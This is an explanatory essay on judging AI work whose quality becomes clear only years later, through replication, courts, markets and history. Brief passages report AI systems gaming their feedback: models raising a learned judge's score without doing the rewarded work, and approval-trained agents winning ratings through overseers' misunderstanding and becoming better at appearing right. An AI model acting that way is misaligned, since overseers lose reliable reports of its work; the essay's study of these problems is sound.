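# Evaluating AI work by outcomes that take years: replication, courts, markets and history as feedback

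## What makes AI work evaluable, and when must the verdict arrive?

The quality of some work becomes clear only long after it is finished. A computer can check a formal proof in seconds, but evaluators must wait for other laboratories to repeat the experiment behind a scientific finding, for a court to rule on a legal argument, or for a policy to run its course. The *verdict* is the result that an institution or event eventually delivers on a piece of work, and the *delay* is the time between the work and the verdict. Delay is a particular problem for AI because developers train models from scores and often replace a model within a year or two of releasing it, so a sound verdict can still come too late for the model that did the work.

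Suppose an education ministry asks an AI system how to help weak readers. The system proposes letting class sizes rise a little and spending the savings on daily small-group tutoring for six-year-olds. An official reads the plan that afternoon and rates it highly because it is clear, lawful and within budget. A month later, a panel of reading researchers gives a more guarded opinion because it doubts the ministry can find enough tutors. The ministry then runs a trial with tutoring in some schools but not others, and compares test scores after three years, when the pupils are nine. The ministry ultimately wanted to improve the pupils' working lives, and the evidence for that is their earnings twenty years after the plan, when they are twenty-six.

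The official and the researchers gave *approval in advance*, meaning they rated the plan before anyone knew its consequences. The trial and the earnings records supply *outcome feedback*, a rating based on what happened afterwards. Most people would trust the later judgements more, but the AI system may have changed by the time they arrive.

### How a model learns from scores, and how long it stays in use

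A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the making of such a model into stages. Developers collect and clean data, then *pre-train* the model on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months. In *post-training*, they give the model good examples to imitate, or they let it produce its own answers and reward the ones they want, a method called reinforcement learning. The rewards come from human preferences or, in subjects such as mathematics and programming, from an automatic check. These rewards are the *training signal*. Software uses them to adjust the parameters so that outputs like the highly rewarded ones become more likely.

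The Chinese developer DeepSeek published an unusually full account of this step. For each question, as DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, explained, an experimental model called R1-Zero produced sixteen answers. A fixed rule scored each one, by comparing the final answer with the known solution or by running the code against test cases, with a further reward for correct formatting. The software then compared each score *r* with the rest of its group:

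advantage = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four of the sixteen answers earn 1 and the other twelve earn 0, each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and training pushes the model towards the right answers and away from the wrong ones. Each training step used 512 scored answers. DeepSeek ran 10,400 steps in about 198 hours, for a total of about 5.3 million scored answers, or about seven per second. Over the run, the model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The ministry's three-year trial would take about 130 times as long as the whole run and would produce a score for one plan.

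Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specifications, then build it into a product, release it, and monitor it in use. They can still fine-tune it after release and connect it to databases of recent facts, but before long they replace it with a successor. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a public list of retirement dates, shows that Claude Opus 4.1 was retired on 5 August 2026, exactly a year after the date in its name. OpenAI set 11 December 2026 as the shutdown date for the version of GPT-5 dated 7 August 2025, about sixteen months later. Some models last longer, such as a version of GPT-4o mini from July 2024 that has a shutdown date in January 2027, but even those thirty months or so are shorter than the trial. If GPT-5 had written the tutoring plan on the date in its name, and the trial had begun that day, the ministry would have had its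 results about twenty months after the shutdown.

Anthropic has committed to preserving the parameters of its retired models for the long term, so somebody could in principle restore one when the verdict on its work comes in. But Anthropic also concedes that researchers lose access to retired models for ongoing and comparative studies, which are the studies a late verdict would call for.

### Approval-directed AI

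An AI system can aim for approval instead of outcomes. Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, describes an agent called Arthur and his human *overseer*, Hugh. Arthur estimates how Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. A goal-directed agent would instead choose whatever it expected to bring about some result in the world. Christiano proposed the design for safety. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has reason to hide the error from its users, but he argues that one with a slightly careless overseer would probably just do mediocre work until somebody noticed. The design is also attractive for slow work because Hugh can rate the tutoring plan today, without waiting for its results.

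Arthur predicts how Hugh would rate each action, so Hugh does not have to rate them all himself. One overseer can therefore serve many agents, and the imagined Hugh can think for far longer than the real one could. Christiano even allows the imagined Hugh powerful computers, many assistants, "very long time periods" and the benefit of hindsight. But in one version of the scheme, Arthur has to learn Hugh's approval from examples that the real Hugh has rated, and the real Hugh has made no ratings with twenty years of hindsight.

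Christiano acknowledges that the quality of Arthur's decisions can rise only to "the minimum of Arthur's ability and Hugh's ability", because Arthur acts only when the action looks good to both of them. An approval-directed chess program, for example, plays the moves Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the best ones. Hugh can raise the limit by judging smaller steps, such as which lines of play the program should explore, or by using one approval-directed system to help him oversee the next. But if he can't tell which tutoring will work, any better judgement Arthur has goes unused.

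The minimum may be the optimistic case. Christiano's Arbital essay grants that an agent which maximises approval might find actions that Hugh rates highly only because he misunderstands them, and it suggests subjecting the agent's internal reasoning to approval as well. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, go further in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, arguing that training on human approval concentrates a model's errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. If so, a weak overseer limits how good the agent's work can be and also makes the agent better at appearing right. Whether approval can replace outcomes despite this is still disputed, but either way much depends on how good the overseer's judgement can be.

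### Who can judge

Work is *human-evaluable* if people can judge its quality well enough to act on the judgement. A single person can judge some work unaided, as the official did, or as anyone can by trying a website to see whether it works. Expert judgement takes training that most people lack; the researchers asked where the tutors would come from, which the official had not thought to do. Institutional judgement comes from a procedure, such as a trial, a court case or a market, and it can overrule everyone's earlier opinions. Tools also let people check things they could not check by eye, or could check only slowly. Mathematicians run proofs through Lean, a program that accepts only valid formal steps, and programmers run unit tests, small programs that try out a piece of code. The economist Tom Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, predicts that writers of all sorts will soon attach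 a checklist of properties that language models have verified, such as whether a legal memo's citations are accurate. Such a tool could check the tutoring plan's arithmetic and references on the first afternoon.

Quick judgement works for some kinds of work and fails for others. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, on which experts reliably agree about the right answer, from fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria. Many fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. Anyone can tell whether there is a bus in a picture, for example, even though nobody can write down exactly what makes it a picture of a bus. Bowkis and colleagues worry about *hard-to-supervise* tasks, which are fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is also systematically flawed, and they add that future AI systems may offer arguments that no human can follow. They observe that in most fields iteration makes up for bad individual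 judgement, because later research or the behaviour of real systems exposes mistakes that reviewers missed. This supports using institutions and events to judge work, but it also means that the correction comes after reviewers have given their verdict.

### Cost, delay and noise

People often call a task "hard to verify" without distinguishing three properties of a check: its cost, how long after the work its result can arrive, and how closely the result tracks the quality of the work. These properties vary independently, as some rough values show.

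| Check | Cost | Delay | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a formal proof through Lean | low | seconds | almost none |
| An official's rating of a reform | low | a day | high |
| A line-by-line expert audit of a long argument | high | weeks | moderate |
| Looking up whether a ten-year election forecast came true | almost nothing | ten years | almost none |
| A school trial | high | three years | moderate |

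The distinction matters because money helps more with some of the three problems than with others. A developer that finds expert audits too expensive can pay for more experts, and can often get its answer sooner by dividing the work among them. But if the answer depends on how a six-year-old is doing at twenty-six, the developer has to wait twenty years, whatever its budget.

Human raters disagree with one another, and Cunningham (2023) noted in *The Influence of AI on Content Moderation and Communication* that the same rater may judge the same item differently on another occasion. Paying for repeated judgements and averaging them can reduce this noise. When DeepSeek-AI needed judgements of which of two answers was more helpful, it put each pair to an earlier model four times in shuffled order, averaged the results and kept only the clear differences. Averaging cannot remove an error that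 every judge shares. DeepSeek also declined to use learned judges for its reasoning tasks, because it had seen models raise such a judge's score without doing what the score was meant to reward.

Waiting doesn't guarantee a clear answer either. A recession in the pupils' early twenties could hide the benefit of good tutoring, and a boom could make bad tutoring look good. A single outcome is an especially unreliable guide to whether a single decision was good. Christiano imagines a bridge that Arthur thinks has a 1% chance of collapse. Arthur would nearly always cross safely, so a rating based only on the result would nearly always reward a reckless choice. Christiano advises Hugh, who rates Arthur's actions, to give a high rating only if Arthur crossed knowing that the bridge was safe.

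The AI researcher Jason Wei has listed the properties that make a task easy to train on. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* he names five:

- objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is
- speed: a check takes a few seconds
- scalability: many solutions can go through the check at once
- low noise: the result tracks the quality of the solution closely
- continuous reward: the check can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them

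Wei's explanation is that a neural network learns most when it can take many steps and each step carries a lot of signal. Speed corresponds to delay, and scalability is close to cost. Wei's example of a slow check shows how delay and cost differ. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but learning whether it benefits a population would take years. A sponsor with enough money could test a hundred diets at once, but each test would still take years.

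Wei's "law", that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, deserves some caution. He points out that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet every condition except continuous reward, and that models have solved most of those proposed so far. But he also says that a benchmark that didn't meet those conditions would struggle to become popular, so the popular benchmarks include few slow or disputed tasks on which anyone could have seen models fail. The mechanism is persuasive without the benchmarks, and DeepSeek's seven scores a second illustrate it well.

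He also notes that people can make a check easier by preparing for it, for instance by writing an answer key. For the tutoring plan, the key would be the future earnings of people who are now learning to read.

### What judgement settles and what the world settles

Another distinction explains why the ministry can learn so little from the official's high rating. Cunningham calls a property of a message *internal* if it depends only on the content, such as whether a joke is funny or a text contains hate speech. An *external* property depends on some fact outside the content, such as whether a claim is true or who really wrote it. In a later note, he says that human judgement is the ground truth for internal properties, so verifying them takes little effort, while the ground truth for external properties lies in the world, and verifying them takes much more. The two formulations agree well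 enough for most writing, but they differ on cases such as formal proofs, whose soundness depends only on what is on the page but isn't determined by human judgement.

The tutoring plan has both internal and external properties. Its clarity is internal, and the official can judge that well, but whether it will raise earnings is external. A reader may treat the first as evidence of the second, and Cunningham shows how this can mislead in a small model that he describes as hasty. A reader wants to know quality *q* but sees only a signal *s* = *q* + *p*, where *p* is polish. The signal is a reliable guide as long as better work also tends to be better presented. It becomes less reliable once language models let everybody add polish with almost no effort, since an AI-written reform plan will be well organised whether or not the reform works.

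Cunningham's contrast concerns how much it takes to establish a fact. For slow work, we also need to separate facts that already exist from those that don't yet. Who wrote a disputed letter is an external fact that may take a lot of work to establish, but it already exists, so a determined investigator might find it within days. Until the tutored pupils reach twenty-six, even a better investigator can only forecast what they will earn at that age.

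### The question

A verdict that arrives after a delay *d* on work done at time *t* can inform only decisions made after *t* + *d*. For the tutoring plan, those decisions fall at very different times. In a training run like DeepSeek's, the software draws a new batch of answers about every eighteen minutes, after it has finished learning from the previous batch. The developer decides some months later whether to release the model, and a year or two after that when to retire it. The ministry decides first whether to try the reform and later whether to keep it. The official's rating arrives in time for the release decision and everything after it. The trial's result comes too late for the training and release of the model that wrote the plan, and probably for its whole working life, but in time for the ministry to decide whether to keep the tutors. The earnings data will probably arrive long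 after that decision too.

Governments that regulate AI face the same timing problem, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly but evidence about their effects accumulates slowly, so early action may be ineffective or harmful, and late action may leave people exposed. Bowkis and colleagues describe AI development as a sequence of agents, each released with fixed abilities and then replaced by a more capable one. In that case, a verdict on one agent's work usually arrives when people are already relying on a later one.

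Whether AI work is evaluable depends on which decision the evaluation is meant to inform. A verdict may exist in principle, be easy to read and nearly free of noise, and still come after every decision it could have informed. The open questions are how often replications, court rulings, market returns and historical outcomes come too late in this way, and whether anything available sooner predicts them well enough to use instead. Such a substitute matters all the more because delay is not the only obstacle to training on these outcomes directly.

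## How long does science take to find out whether a result holds?

The reading researchers who advised the ministry would have relied on published studies of tutoring, and a published study has usually passed only a weak test. Referees read a paper before a journal accepts it, but they rarely repeat the work. A stronger test is *replication*, in which another team studies the same question with new data. Replication is the closest empirical science comes to settling whether a finding is right, and this applies to findings from both people and AI systems.

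Much of the recent evidence about replication comes from SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme that began in 2019 with money from DARPA, the US military's research agency. It aimed to test how well people and software can predict which published claims will hold up, and it needed replications to check their predictions. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo, Daley and colleagues, April 2026) reports the results of those replications.

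### What SCORE did and found

The SCORE team randomly sampled 3,900 papers from 2009 to 2018 from 62 journals in business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology. It made 1,500 of them eligible for replication and took at least one claim of a positive result from each. It then looked for researchers with the right expertise and resources. The replicated papers were not a random sample, because their selection depended on which replications were feasible. Teams began work on 198 papers and finished 164, which gave results on 274 claims.

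Each team first wrote out its methods and planned analysis. An independent editor sent the plan to reviewers, including one of the original researchers if any agreed, and the team registered the approved version before it began. For 98 of the papers the teams collected new data, and for the other 66 they found existing data that the original researchers had not used. The samples were large enough that, if an original study had measured its effect correctly, the median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting it.

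A replication usually counts as successful if it finds a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original. By convention, a result is significant if data at least that extreme would occur less than 5% of the time when there is no effect. By this criterion, 151 of the 274 claims (55.1%) replicated. Some papers supplied several claims, and when Tyner and colleagues gave every paper equal weight, the rate fell to 49.3% (95% confidence interval 43.8% to 54.7%). Most of the failures showed no clear effect, but for 24 claims the replication found a significant effect in the opposite direction.

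The effects were also smaller in the replications. Tyner and colleagues converted the results to correlations where they could, with 0 meaning no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The median correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that goes with variation in the other, so for the typical finding that share fell from about 6% to about 1%.

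Some of this fall was bound to happen, because a study that overestimates an effect by luck is more likely to reach significance, and SCORE replicated only positive results. But SCORE's choice of claims can't have added much to the fall, because the published literature already favoured positive results. When the team went through every result in 200 of the papers, it estimated that about 90% were significant.

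Success rates by discipline ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education. But only thirteen papers were from education, and differences of this size could easily arise by chance.

### Where the years went

Counting by calendar year, the verdicts appeared between 8 and 17 years after the papers. An earlier project, which Keener described in *Psychology's Failure to Replicate*, was slightly faster. It tried to repeat 100 psychology studies from 2008 and reported in August 2015, seven years later, that 39% had held up.

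The experiments probably account for only a small part of SCORE's delay. The papers had been in print for one to ten years when the programme started. The team had finished and shared at least some of its replications by January 2023, according to *Evaluating meta-analysis as a replication success measure*, a separate paper that used 17 of them. The team submitted its own paper in March 2025, and *Nature* accepted it in December and published it the following April. So those results existed for more than three years before most people could read them.

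Unlike the wait for the tutored pupils' earnings, a funder could shorten this delay by commissioning replications as soon as papers appear and publishing each result when it is ready. That would save a lot of time, but someone who had seen the results in January 2023 would still have waited between 5 and 14 years, several times as long as most language models stay in use.

The labour is harder to measure. SCORE as a whole involved 865 researchers, and the replication paper lists 292 authors, about 1.8 for each paper replicated or just over one for each claim. The earlier psychology project had 270 scientists for its 100 studies. A head count is a poor measure of hours, since some people may have run several replications and others may have given a day's advice. Even so, it took roughly 300 people to produce 274 verdicts, while the automatic rule that scored answers in DeepSeek's training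 run produced that many in about forty seconds.

Most papers never have their results checked in this way. SCORE was an unusually large effort, yet it checked only about one in nine of the papers it had marked as eligible. The others have still not been checked and may never be, so the figure of 8 to 17 years applies only to papers that were.

An assessment of a whole field can also go out of date. The Center for Open Science (2026), in *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, notes that many journals have tightened their rules on sharing data and code since 2018, so newer research may hold up better. Using SCORE's 49% to judge a paper from this year assumes that researchers still work as they did a decade ago.

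### Why one replication settles so little

Even after all this, a reader may not know whether a particular claim is true. Part of the trouble is deciding what success means. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen yes-or-no measures that statisticians have proposed, as far as each could be applied, and the share of papers that passed ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. Five of them show how this happens:

| Question | Papers that pass |
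|---|---|
| Do the original and replication data, pooled, show a significant effect? | 74.8% |
| Is the replication compatible with an effect the original study could have detected? | 69.3% |
| Is the replication significant in the same direction? | 49.3% |
| Does the replication's estimate fall inside the original's margin of error? | 38.6% |
| Does the original's estimate fall inside the replication's margin of error? | 28.6% |

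The first measure is lenient because it counts the original result, already known to be positive, as evidence for itself. The last is too strict in two ways. A large replication has a narrow margin of error, so the result fails if the original study exaggerated the effect even modestly, and it also fails if the replication finds a *stronger* effect.

Lakens (2026), in *There are 13 ways to analyse a replication study*, objects to treating these as thirteen measurements of one quantity, and especially to taking their median. He argues that a replication should test whether researchers can make the same claims again from new data. Original papers typically claim that an effect exists in some direction and, in practice, that it is roughly a certain size. Only two of the measures, statistical significance and a comparison of effect sizes, test those claims. The other eleven are legitimate answers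 to other questions. This seems right, and it means the 46-point spread exaggerates how uncertain the results are. But the two measures he keeps can still disagree about the same study. A replication of the tutoring research might find a clear benefit that is less than half the original, and whether the tutoring was still worthwhile would depend on what the tutors cost.

Even when people agree on the question, noise remains. Van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, examined how well several of the measures perform on studies like SCORE's. They assumed true correlations of 0, 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 and took sample sizes from the SCORE data. For each combination, they paired each of 100 possible significant results of the original study with each of 100 possible results of the replication, and counted how often each measure gave the right answer across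 the 10,000 pairs. Checking whether the replication was significant in the same direction as the original worked well with true correlations of 0.3 or more. With a true correlation of 0.1, the replication needed about 2,200 participants or other observations for this check to work well, but the median replication in the data had 556.

The arithmetic behind this is short. After a standard transformation that hardly changes small values, the standard error of a correlation, which measures how far chance typically moves it, depends only on the sample size *N*:

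standard error ≈ 1 / √(*N* − 3)

With a sample of 556, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.043. A true correlation of 0.10 is about 2.4 standard errors from zero, and the threshold for significance is 1.96, so about 35% of replications will miss the threshold by chance. With 2,231 observations, less than 1% will. SCORE's 99.6% chance of detection was for effects as large as the original studies had reported, but the typical effect turned out to be less than half that size.

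A significant replication is stronger evidence for an effect than a non-significant one is against it. Suppose a reader thinks a claimed effect is equally likely to be 0.10 or zero. A significant replication of median size should make that reader about 96% confident that the effect is real, while a non-significant one should still leave about a one-in-four chance that it is. The statistics blog Data Colada similarly argues that an inconclusive replication is not a failed one, because a failure requires data that support the absence of a detectable effect.

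van Aert and colleagues concluded that one original study and one replication often contain too little information for a definite answer. They recommend combining the two to estimate the effect, with a correction for the fact that the original was probably selected for being positive. The method that performed best in their tests found evidence of some effect in 72.9% of pairs, compared with 58.7% for the replications alone. The higher figure suggests that a fair number of "failures" concern effects that are real but small, although the method assumes that both studies measured the same true effect.

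They also asked which of four sizes (zero, small, medium or large) best fitted each pair. In 22.7% of the pairs, no size reached a probability of 75%. In psychology, where the original samples were small, the figure was 36.6%.

Some of the uncertainty comes from deciding how to repeat a study, rather than from sample size. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as its stimulus. A team repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country, and each choice assumes something different about what mattered in the original. The longer the delay, the more such choices a team faces, so a later replication may be a less direct test of the original result. Even when a replication succeeds, both studies may share the same faulty measure, in which case the result can be repeatable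 and still not mean what the researchers thought.

Tyner and colleagues argue that the verdict on any one study matters little in the long run, because a field builds up evidence over many studies and improves its explanations until they account for the variation. That is reasonable reassurance about a field as a whole, but it helps less if somebody wants to know whether one particular piece of work was good. A dependable answer then requires several replications, and about 95% of the claims in SCORE received just one.

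### A faster check on a narrower question

Researchers can find out much sooner whether a paper's numbers follow from its data. They check this, known as *reproducibility*, by rerunning the same analysis on the same data. In *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (September 2026), Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio reported on 64 articles that the journal *Psychological Science* published in 2024 and 2025. They work with the Institute for Replication, which organised 67 independent teams to follow a standard protocol. The oldest of the 64 articles had been out for less than three years when the report appeared, and the newest for less than one.

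When the teams started from the researchers' final dataset, 58.2% of the articles reproduced fully and only 9.0% did not reproduce at all. When they started from the raw data, full reproductions fell to 28.4% and complete failures rose to 37.3%. Brodeur and colleagues attribute the difference to the steps before the main analysis, such as cleaning the data, deciding whom to exclude and constructing variables. Researchers can easily leave those steps undocumented, and someone who reads only the finished paper cannot check them.

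SCORE tried the same kind of check on older papers, but data were available for only 24% of 600 papers, according to the Center for Open Science. Of the 143 papers tested, 74% reproduced at least approximately and 54% precisely. Where the original team had shared both data and code, those figures were 91% and 77%. Sharing files takes very little work compared with running a replication, and it lets other researchers complete this kind of check within weeks or months of publication.

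A slightly more demanding check is to give the same data to other analysts and let them choose their own methods. SCORE did this for 100 papers, with at least five analysts for each. Only 34% of the reanalyses landed within a narrow margin of the original estimate, but 74% reached the same conclusion. The choice of analyst evidently affected the effect sizes more than the conclusions.

Both checks catch real mistakes, and an AI system's analysis could go through them before anyone relied on it. But they cannot show whether the tutoring worked because of the tutors or because the researchers happened to study an unusual set of schools. A result can be reproduced exactly from the original data and still fail with new participants, and the checks don't seem to predict replication well enough to replace it. In another SCORE paper, summarised by the Center for Open Science, the programme's various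 measures of repeatability and credibility were only weakly related to one another.

### Waiting to learn whether a result matters

Replication doesn't measure whether a finding is important, which scientists care about at least as much. A human or AI researcher could achieve an excellent replication rate by restating what everyone already knows. Tyner and colleagues note that nobody knows the best replication rate for a science, since researchers who take risks on unlikely ideas will produce many false leads along with a few large discoveries.

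A result's importance can take much longer to establish than its truth. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on inheritance in peas in 1866, and biologists took little notice until 1900, when other botanists arrived at similar results. Students of science call such papers "sleeping beauties". Another team could have confirmed Mendel's ratios in the 1870s by growing more peas for a few seasons, but that probably would not have shown that a whole science would grow out of the result, because that depended on what other biologists later discovered.

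Developers of AI research tools have run into this problem. *pAI/MSc* (Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that turns a researcher's hypothesis into a draft paper, and compares it with AutoResearch, in which an agent repeatedly edits a model's training program. Each AutoResearch experiment lasts at most five minutes and ends with a number that measures how well the model predicts text. Abdelmoneum and colleagues argue that academic research has no quick score that captures novelty, correctness and long-run value together, although a system can often check a step in a proof. One reason they cite is sleeping beauties, papers that go largely unnoticed for years before their value is recognised. They therefore built their system around internal criticism and human judgement.

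Climate science is a well-known case with higher stakes. In 1896 the Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius made the first estimate of how much human emissions of carbon dioxide would warm the planet. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI, dates something like a scientific consensus to about eighty years later. That figure is rough, because the blog's reference for this history is a conversation with ChatGPT and a consensus has no exact date. Arrhenius had died by then. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its first assessment in 1990, 94 years after his estimate.

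### Judging before the decisive test

These long delays may make scientists seem to know less at any given time than they do. Arrhenius had good reasons for his claim before there was a consensus. Planned Obsolescence compares science to a court, which excludes some informative evidence because it can't let everyone argue from rumour and instinct. Scientific institutions likewise insist on evidence that will persuade people who started out disagreeing. They therefore reach the truth more slowly than an ideal reasoner would, and more slowly than some individual scientists have.

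On this view, a late verdict mostly serves to make people agree on an answer that a well-informed person may have known for years. For example, Copernicus published his theory in 1543. If the Earth goes round the Sun, as he claimed, the nearer stars should appear to shift slightly over a year. Friedrich Bessel did not publish a convincing measurement of that shift until 1838. Astronomers had accepted that the Earth moves long before then, because Kepler's version of the theory predicted the positions of the planets well and Newton's physics explained their motion. An overseer who refused to rate Copernicus's work until the shift was found would have waited nearly three centuries unnecessarily.

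If AI work is like this, its overseers could score research using expert judgement at the time, without waiting for the formal verdict. They would need to know whose judgement to trust, and history suggests this can be hard. Tycho Brahe, the best observer of the sixteenth century, looked for the apparent shift in the stars that a moving Earth would cause, failed to find it, and took this as evidence that the Earth stood still. His reasoning was careful, but he was wrong because the stars are much further away than he was willing to believe. At the time, it would have been hard to say why Copernicus's admirers deserved more trust than he did.

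Hindsight also favours people who turned out to be right. Historians remember Arrhenius's estimate because the planet warmed, but few people remember the confident estimates from 1896 that led nowhere. To measure how good early judgement is, somebody has to record the judgements before the outcomes are known, then count the misses as well as the hits. SCORE did this when it asked people to forecast its replications, and its best forecasting methods were right about three times in four. But those forecasts were about whether a result would hold. A similar test of which results will matter could take decades, as recognition of Mendel's paper did.

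## What do courts, markets and historical outcomes settle, and how late?

Most professionals work outside laboratories. Lawyers, investors and civil servants learn how well they did from courts, markets and later events, and an AI system that drafts contracts or designs reforms will depend on the same sources. All three could apply to the tutoring plan. Parents might sue over the larger classes, investors might bid for shares in a tutoring company, and historians might one day decide how the reform affected a generation of pupils. Evaluators could learn something about the plan from each result, but not quite whether it was good.

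### What a ruling decides

Suppose the parents argue that the ministry had no power to raise class sizes without consulting them. The judge has to decide what the law required of the ministry, and so may strike down a plan that would have taught thousands of children to read or uphold a useless one. The outcome of a case doesn't reliably show the quality of the legal work either, since an excellent brief can lose because the client did what the other side alleges. Courts come closest to judging quality when somebody sues a professional for negligence, but even then they decide only whether the work fell below a reasonable standard, not how good it was.

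Many civil cases are decided without any argument about the merits. The Law Gazette reported that civil courts in England and Wales issued 368,000 judgments between April and June 2026. Of these, 94% were default judgments, which claimants usually win because the defendant never responded. An AI system that files debt claims could therefore build a nearly perfect court record without anyone examining its reasoning.

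Disputes that do go to trial take a long time to get there. The U.S. Courts' *Judicial Caseload Profile* puts the median time from filing to civil trial in the federal district courts at 33.7 months for the year to June 2026, up from 28.3 months five years earlier. In England and Wales the median in spring 2026 was much shorter, at 55.9 weeks for larger claims and 41 weeks for small ones. The averages, which a few very slow cases pull upwards, were 69.1 and 48.5 weeks, according to Legal Futures' *Record number of claims lodged at the county court*. At these medians, a larger claim filed on 7 August 2025, the date in the name of that version of GPT-5, would reach trial about three months before the model's shutdown date in England and Wales, and about a year and a half after it in a US federal court.

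The wait for a civil trial also depends heavily on the district. U.S. Courts' *Time Intervals from Filing Date to Beginning Date for Completed Civil Trials* gives median waits from filing to the start of trial of 15.6 months in the Eastern District of Virginia and 66.8 months in the Eastern District of California for the year to September 2025. The two districts hear different mixes of cases, but much of the gap probably comes from workloads and how judges manage them. Money and better organisation could shorten this delay, as they could the delay in publishing replications.

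These figures start from the day of filing, which may come years after the work. If an AI system drafts a supply contract with a badly worded clause, nobody will notice until the two companies disagree about what it means. In England, a company generally has six years from the breach to sue. If the companies never disagree about the clause, no court will read it.

### The disputes that never reach a judge

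Even when somebody sues, a trial is unlikely. U.S. Courts' *Median Time Intervals From Filing to Disposition of Civil Cases Terminated* counts 355,243 federal civil cases that ended in the year to September 2025, of which 1,462, or 0.4%, ended during trial. One district, Northern Florida, supplied 148,428 of the cases, probably because of mass litigation over earplugs, which CPR's *MDL Cases Soar* calls the largest docket of its kind in history. Without that district, the share rises to 0.7%, and about a quarter of the remaining cases ended without any action by the court. The share that goes to trial is higher in England and Wales, but still small. The Ministry of Justice's *Civil Justice Statistics Quarterly* (2025) recorded 479,000 new county court claims, 76,000 defences and 14,000 trials between July and September 2025.

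The cases that reach trial are also an odd sample. George Priest and Benjamin Klein explained why in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984). Suppose a claim is worth *J* if it succeeds, the claimant puts the chance of success at *c*, the defendant puts it at *d*, and a trial would cost the two sides *K* more in total than a settlement. The claimant will take any offer that beats the expected result of a trial, and the defendant will pay anything up to the expected loss. They can therefore find a sum that suits them both unless

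(*c* − *d*) × *J* > *K*

When two sides dispute a £100,000 contract claim and a trial would add £30,000 to their combined costs, they go to trial only if the claimant rates its chance of winning more than 30 percentage points higher than the defendant does. If the contract plainly favours the claimant, the two estimates might be 95% and 90%, and the sides will settle. If the contract is ambiguous, the estimates might be 70% and 35%, and they will go to trial. Trials therefore come mostly from disputes that could go either way. Priest and Klein showed that if both sides have the same amount at stake and estimate their chances fairly accurately, claimants will win close to half of all trials, whatever the legal standard.

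This makes trial results a poor measure of legal work. A lawyer or AI system that drafts very clear contracts will see few of them in court, and those few will be close cases. The resulting trial record might look no better than a careless drafter's, even if the careless drafter has ten times as many disputes.

Real win rates often differ from 50%, for example when one side knows more than the other, or when an insurer fights a small claim to discourage others. *Inferences from Litigated Cases* (Daniel Klerman and Yoon-Ho Alex Lee, 2014) argues that selection is usually only partial, so trial results still carry some information about the law and the disputes behind them. A researcher comparing thousands of cases can use that information, but it is much less useful for judging whether one contract was well drafted.

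### When the court is wrong

Most of what people know about judicial error comes from criminal courts, because prisoners have a strong reason to keep contesting a verdict. The National Registry of Exonerations' *2024 Annual Report* (2025), from a project at three American universities, recorded 147 people cleared in 2024 after a conviction. They had lost an average of 13.5 years to wrongful imprisonment. The Registry's next report, quoted in Levy (2026), *National Registry of Exonerations*, counts 97 exonerations in 2025, the lowest total in any of its annual reports since 2013. Counts for recent years usually rise as the Registry hears of more cases, and the 2024 figure has already grown from 147 to 158.

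Years in prison are a different measure from the delay between the wrong verdict and its correction, which can be far longer. These are some of the people whose cases the two reports describe:

| Person | Convicted | Exonerated | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raymond Gaines | 1976 | 2025 | 49 |
| Kerry Max Cook | 1978 | 2024 | 46 |
| Sandra Hemme | 1981 | 2024 | 43 |
| Subramanyam Vedam | 1983 | 2025 | 42 |
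| Sherman Townsend | 1998 | 2025 | 27 |
| Gilbert Merritt | 2001 | 2024 | 23 |
| Charlotte Pleytez | 2009 | 2024 | 15 |
| Patience Frazier | 2019 | 2025 | 6 |

The Registry picked these cases because they are striking, so they are weak evidence of the typical delay. But they do show that people can wait many years after release to be officially cleared. Townsend left prison in 2007 and waited another eighteen years for a pardon. Cook pleaded guilty in 1999 in exchange for his release, and two months later DNA results tied another man to the evidence. A Texas court declared Cook innocent in 2024. A well-informed person could have reached the right answer decades before the institution did, as with the Earth's motion.

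Extra jurors would not have prevented many of these mistakes, because the jurors never saw all the evidence. In 55 of the 97 cases from 2025, police or prosecutors failed to disclose evidence that would have helped the defence, according to extracts in Levy (2026), *Putting the spotlight on 'Official misconduct'*. A court can judge only the evidence the parties give it, and a court judging an AI system's work from records the developer supplied would have the same limit.

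Nobody knows how often courts convict innocent people. Most false convictions are never corrected and so never counted, the Registry's editor, Barbara O'Brien, explained in Queens Eagle's *Wrongfully incarcerated Americans have served at least 25,000 years in prison*. The best estimate is for death sentences, which lawyers re-examine more thoroughly than any others. Samuel Gross, O'Brien and colleagues estimated in 2014 that at least 4.1% of people sentenced to death in American courts are innocent. There is hardly any evidence on how often courts acquit guilty people, since American law forbids a second trial after an acquittal.

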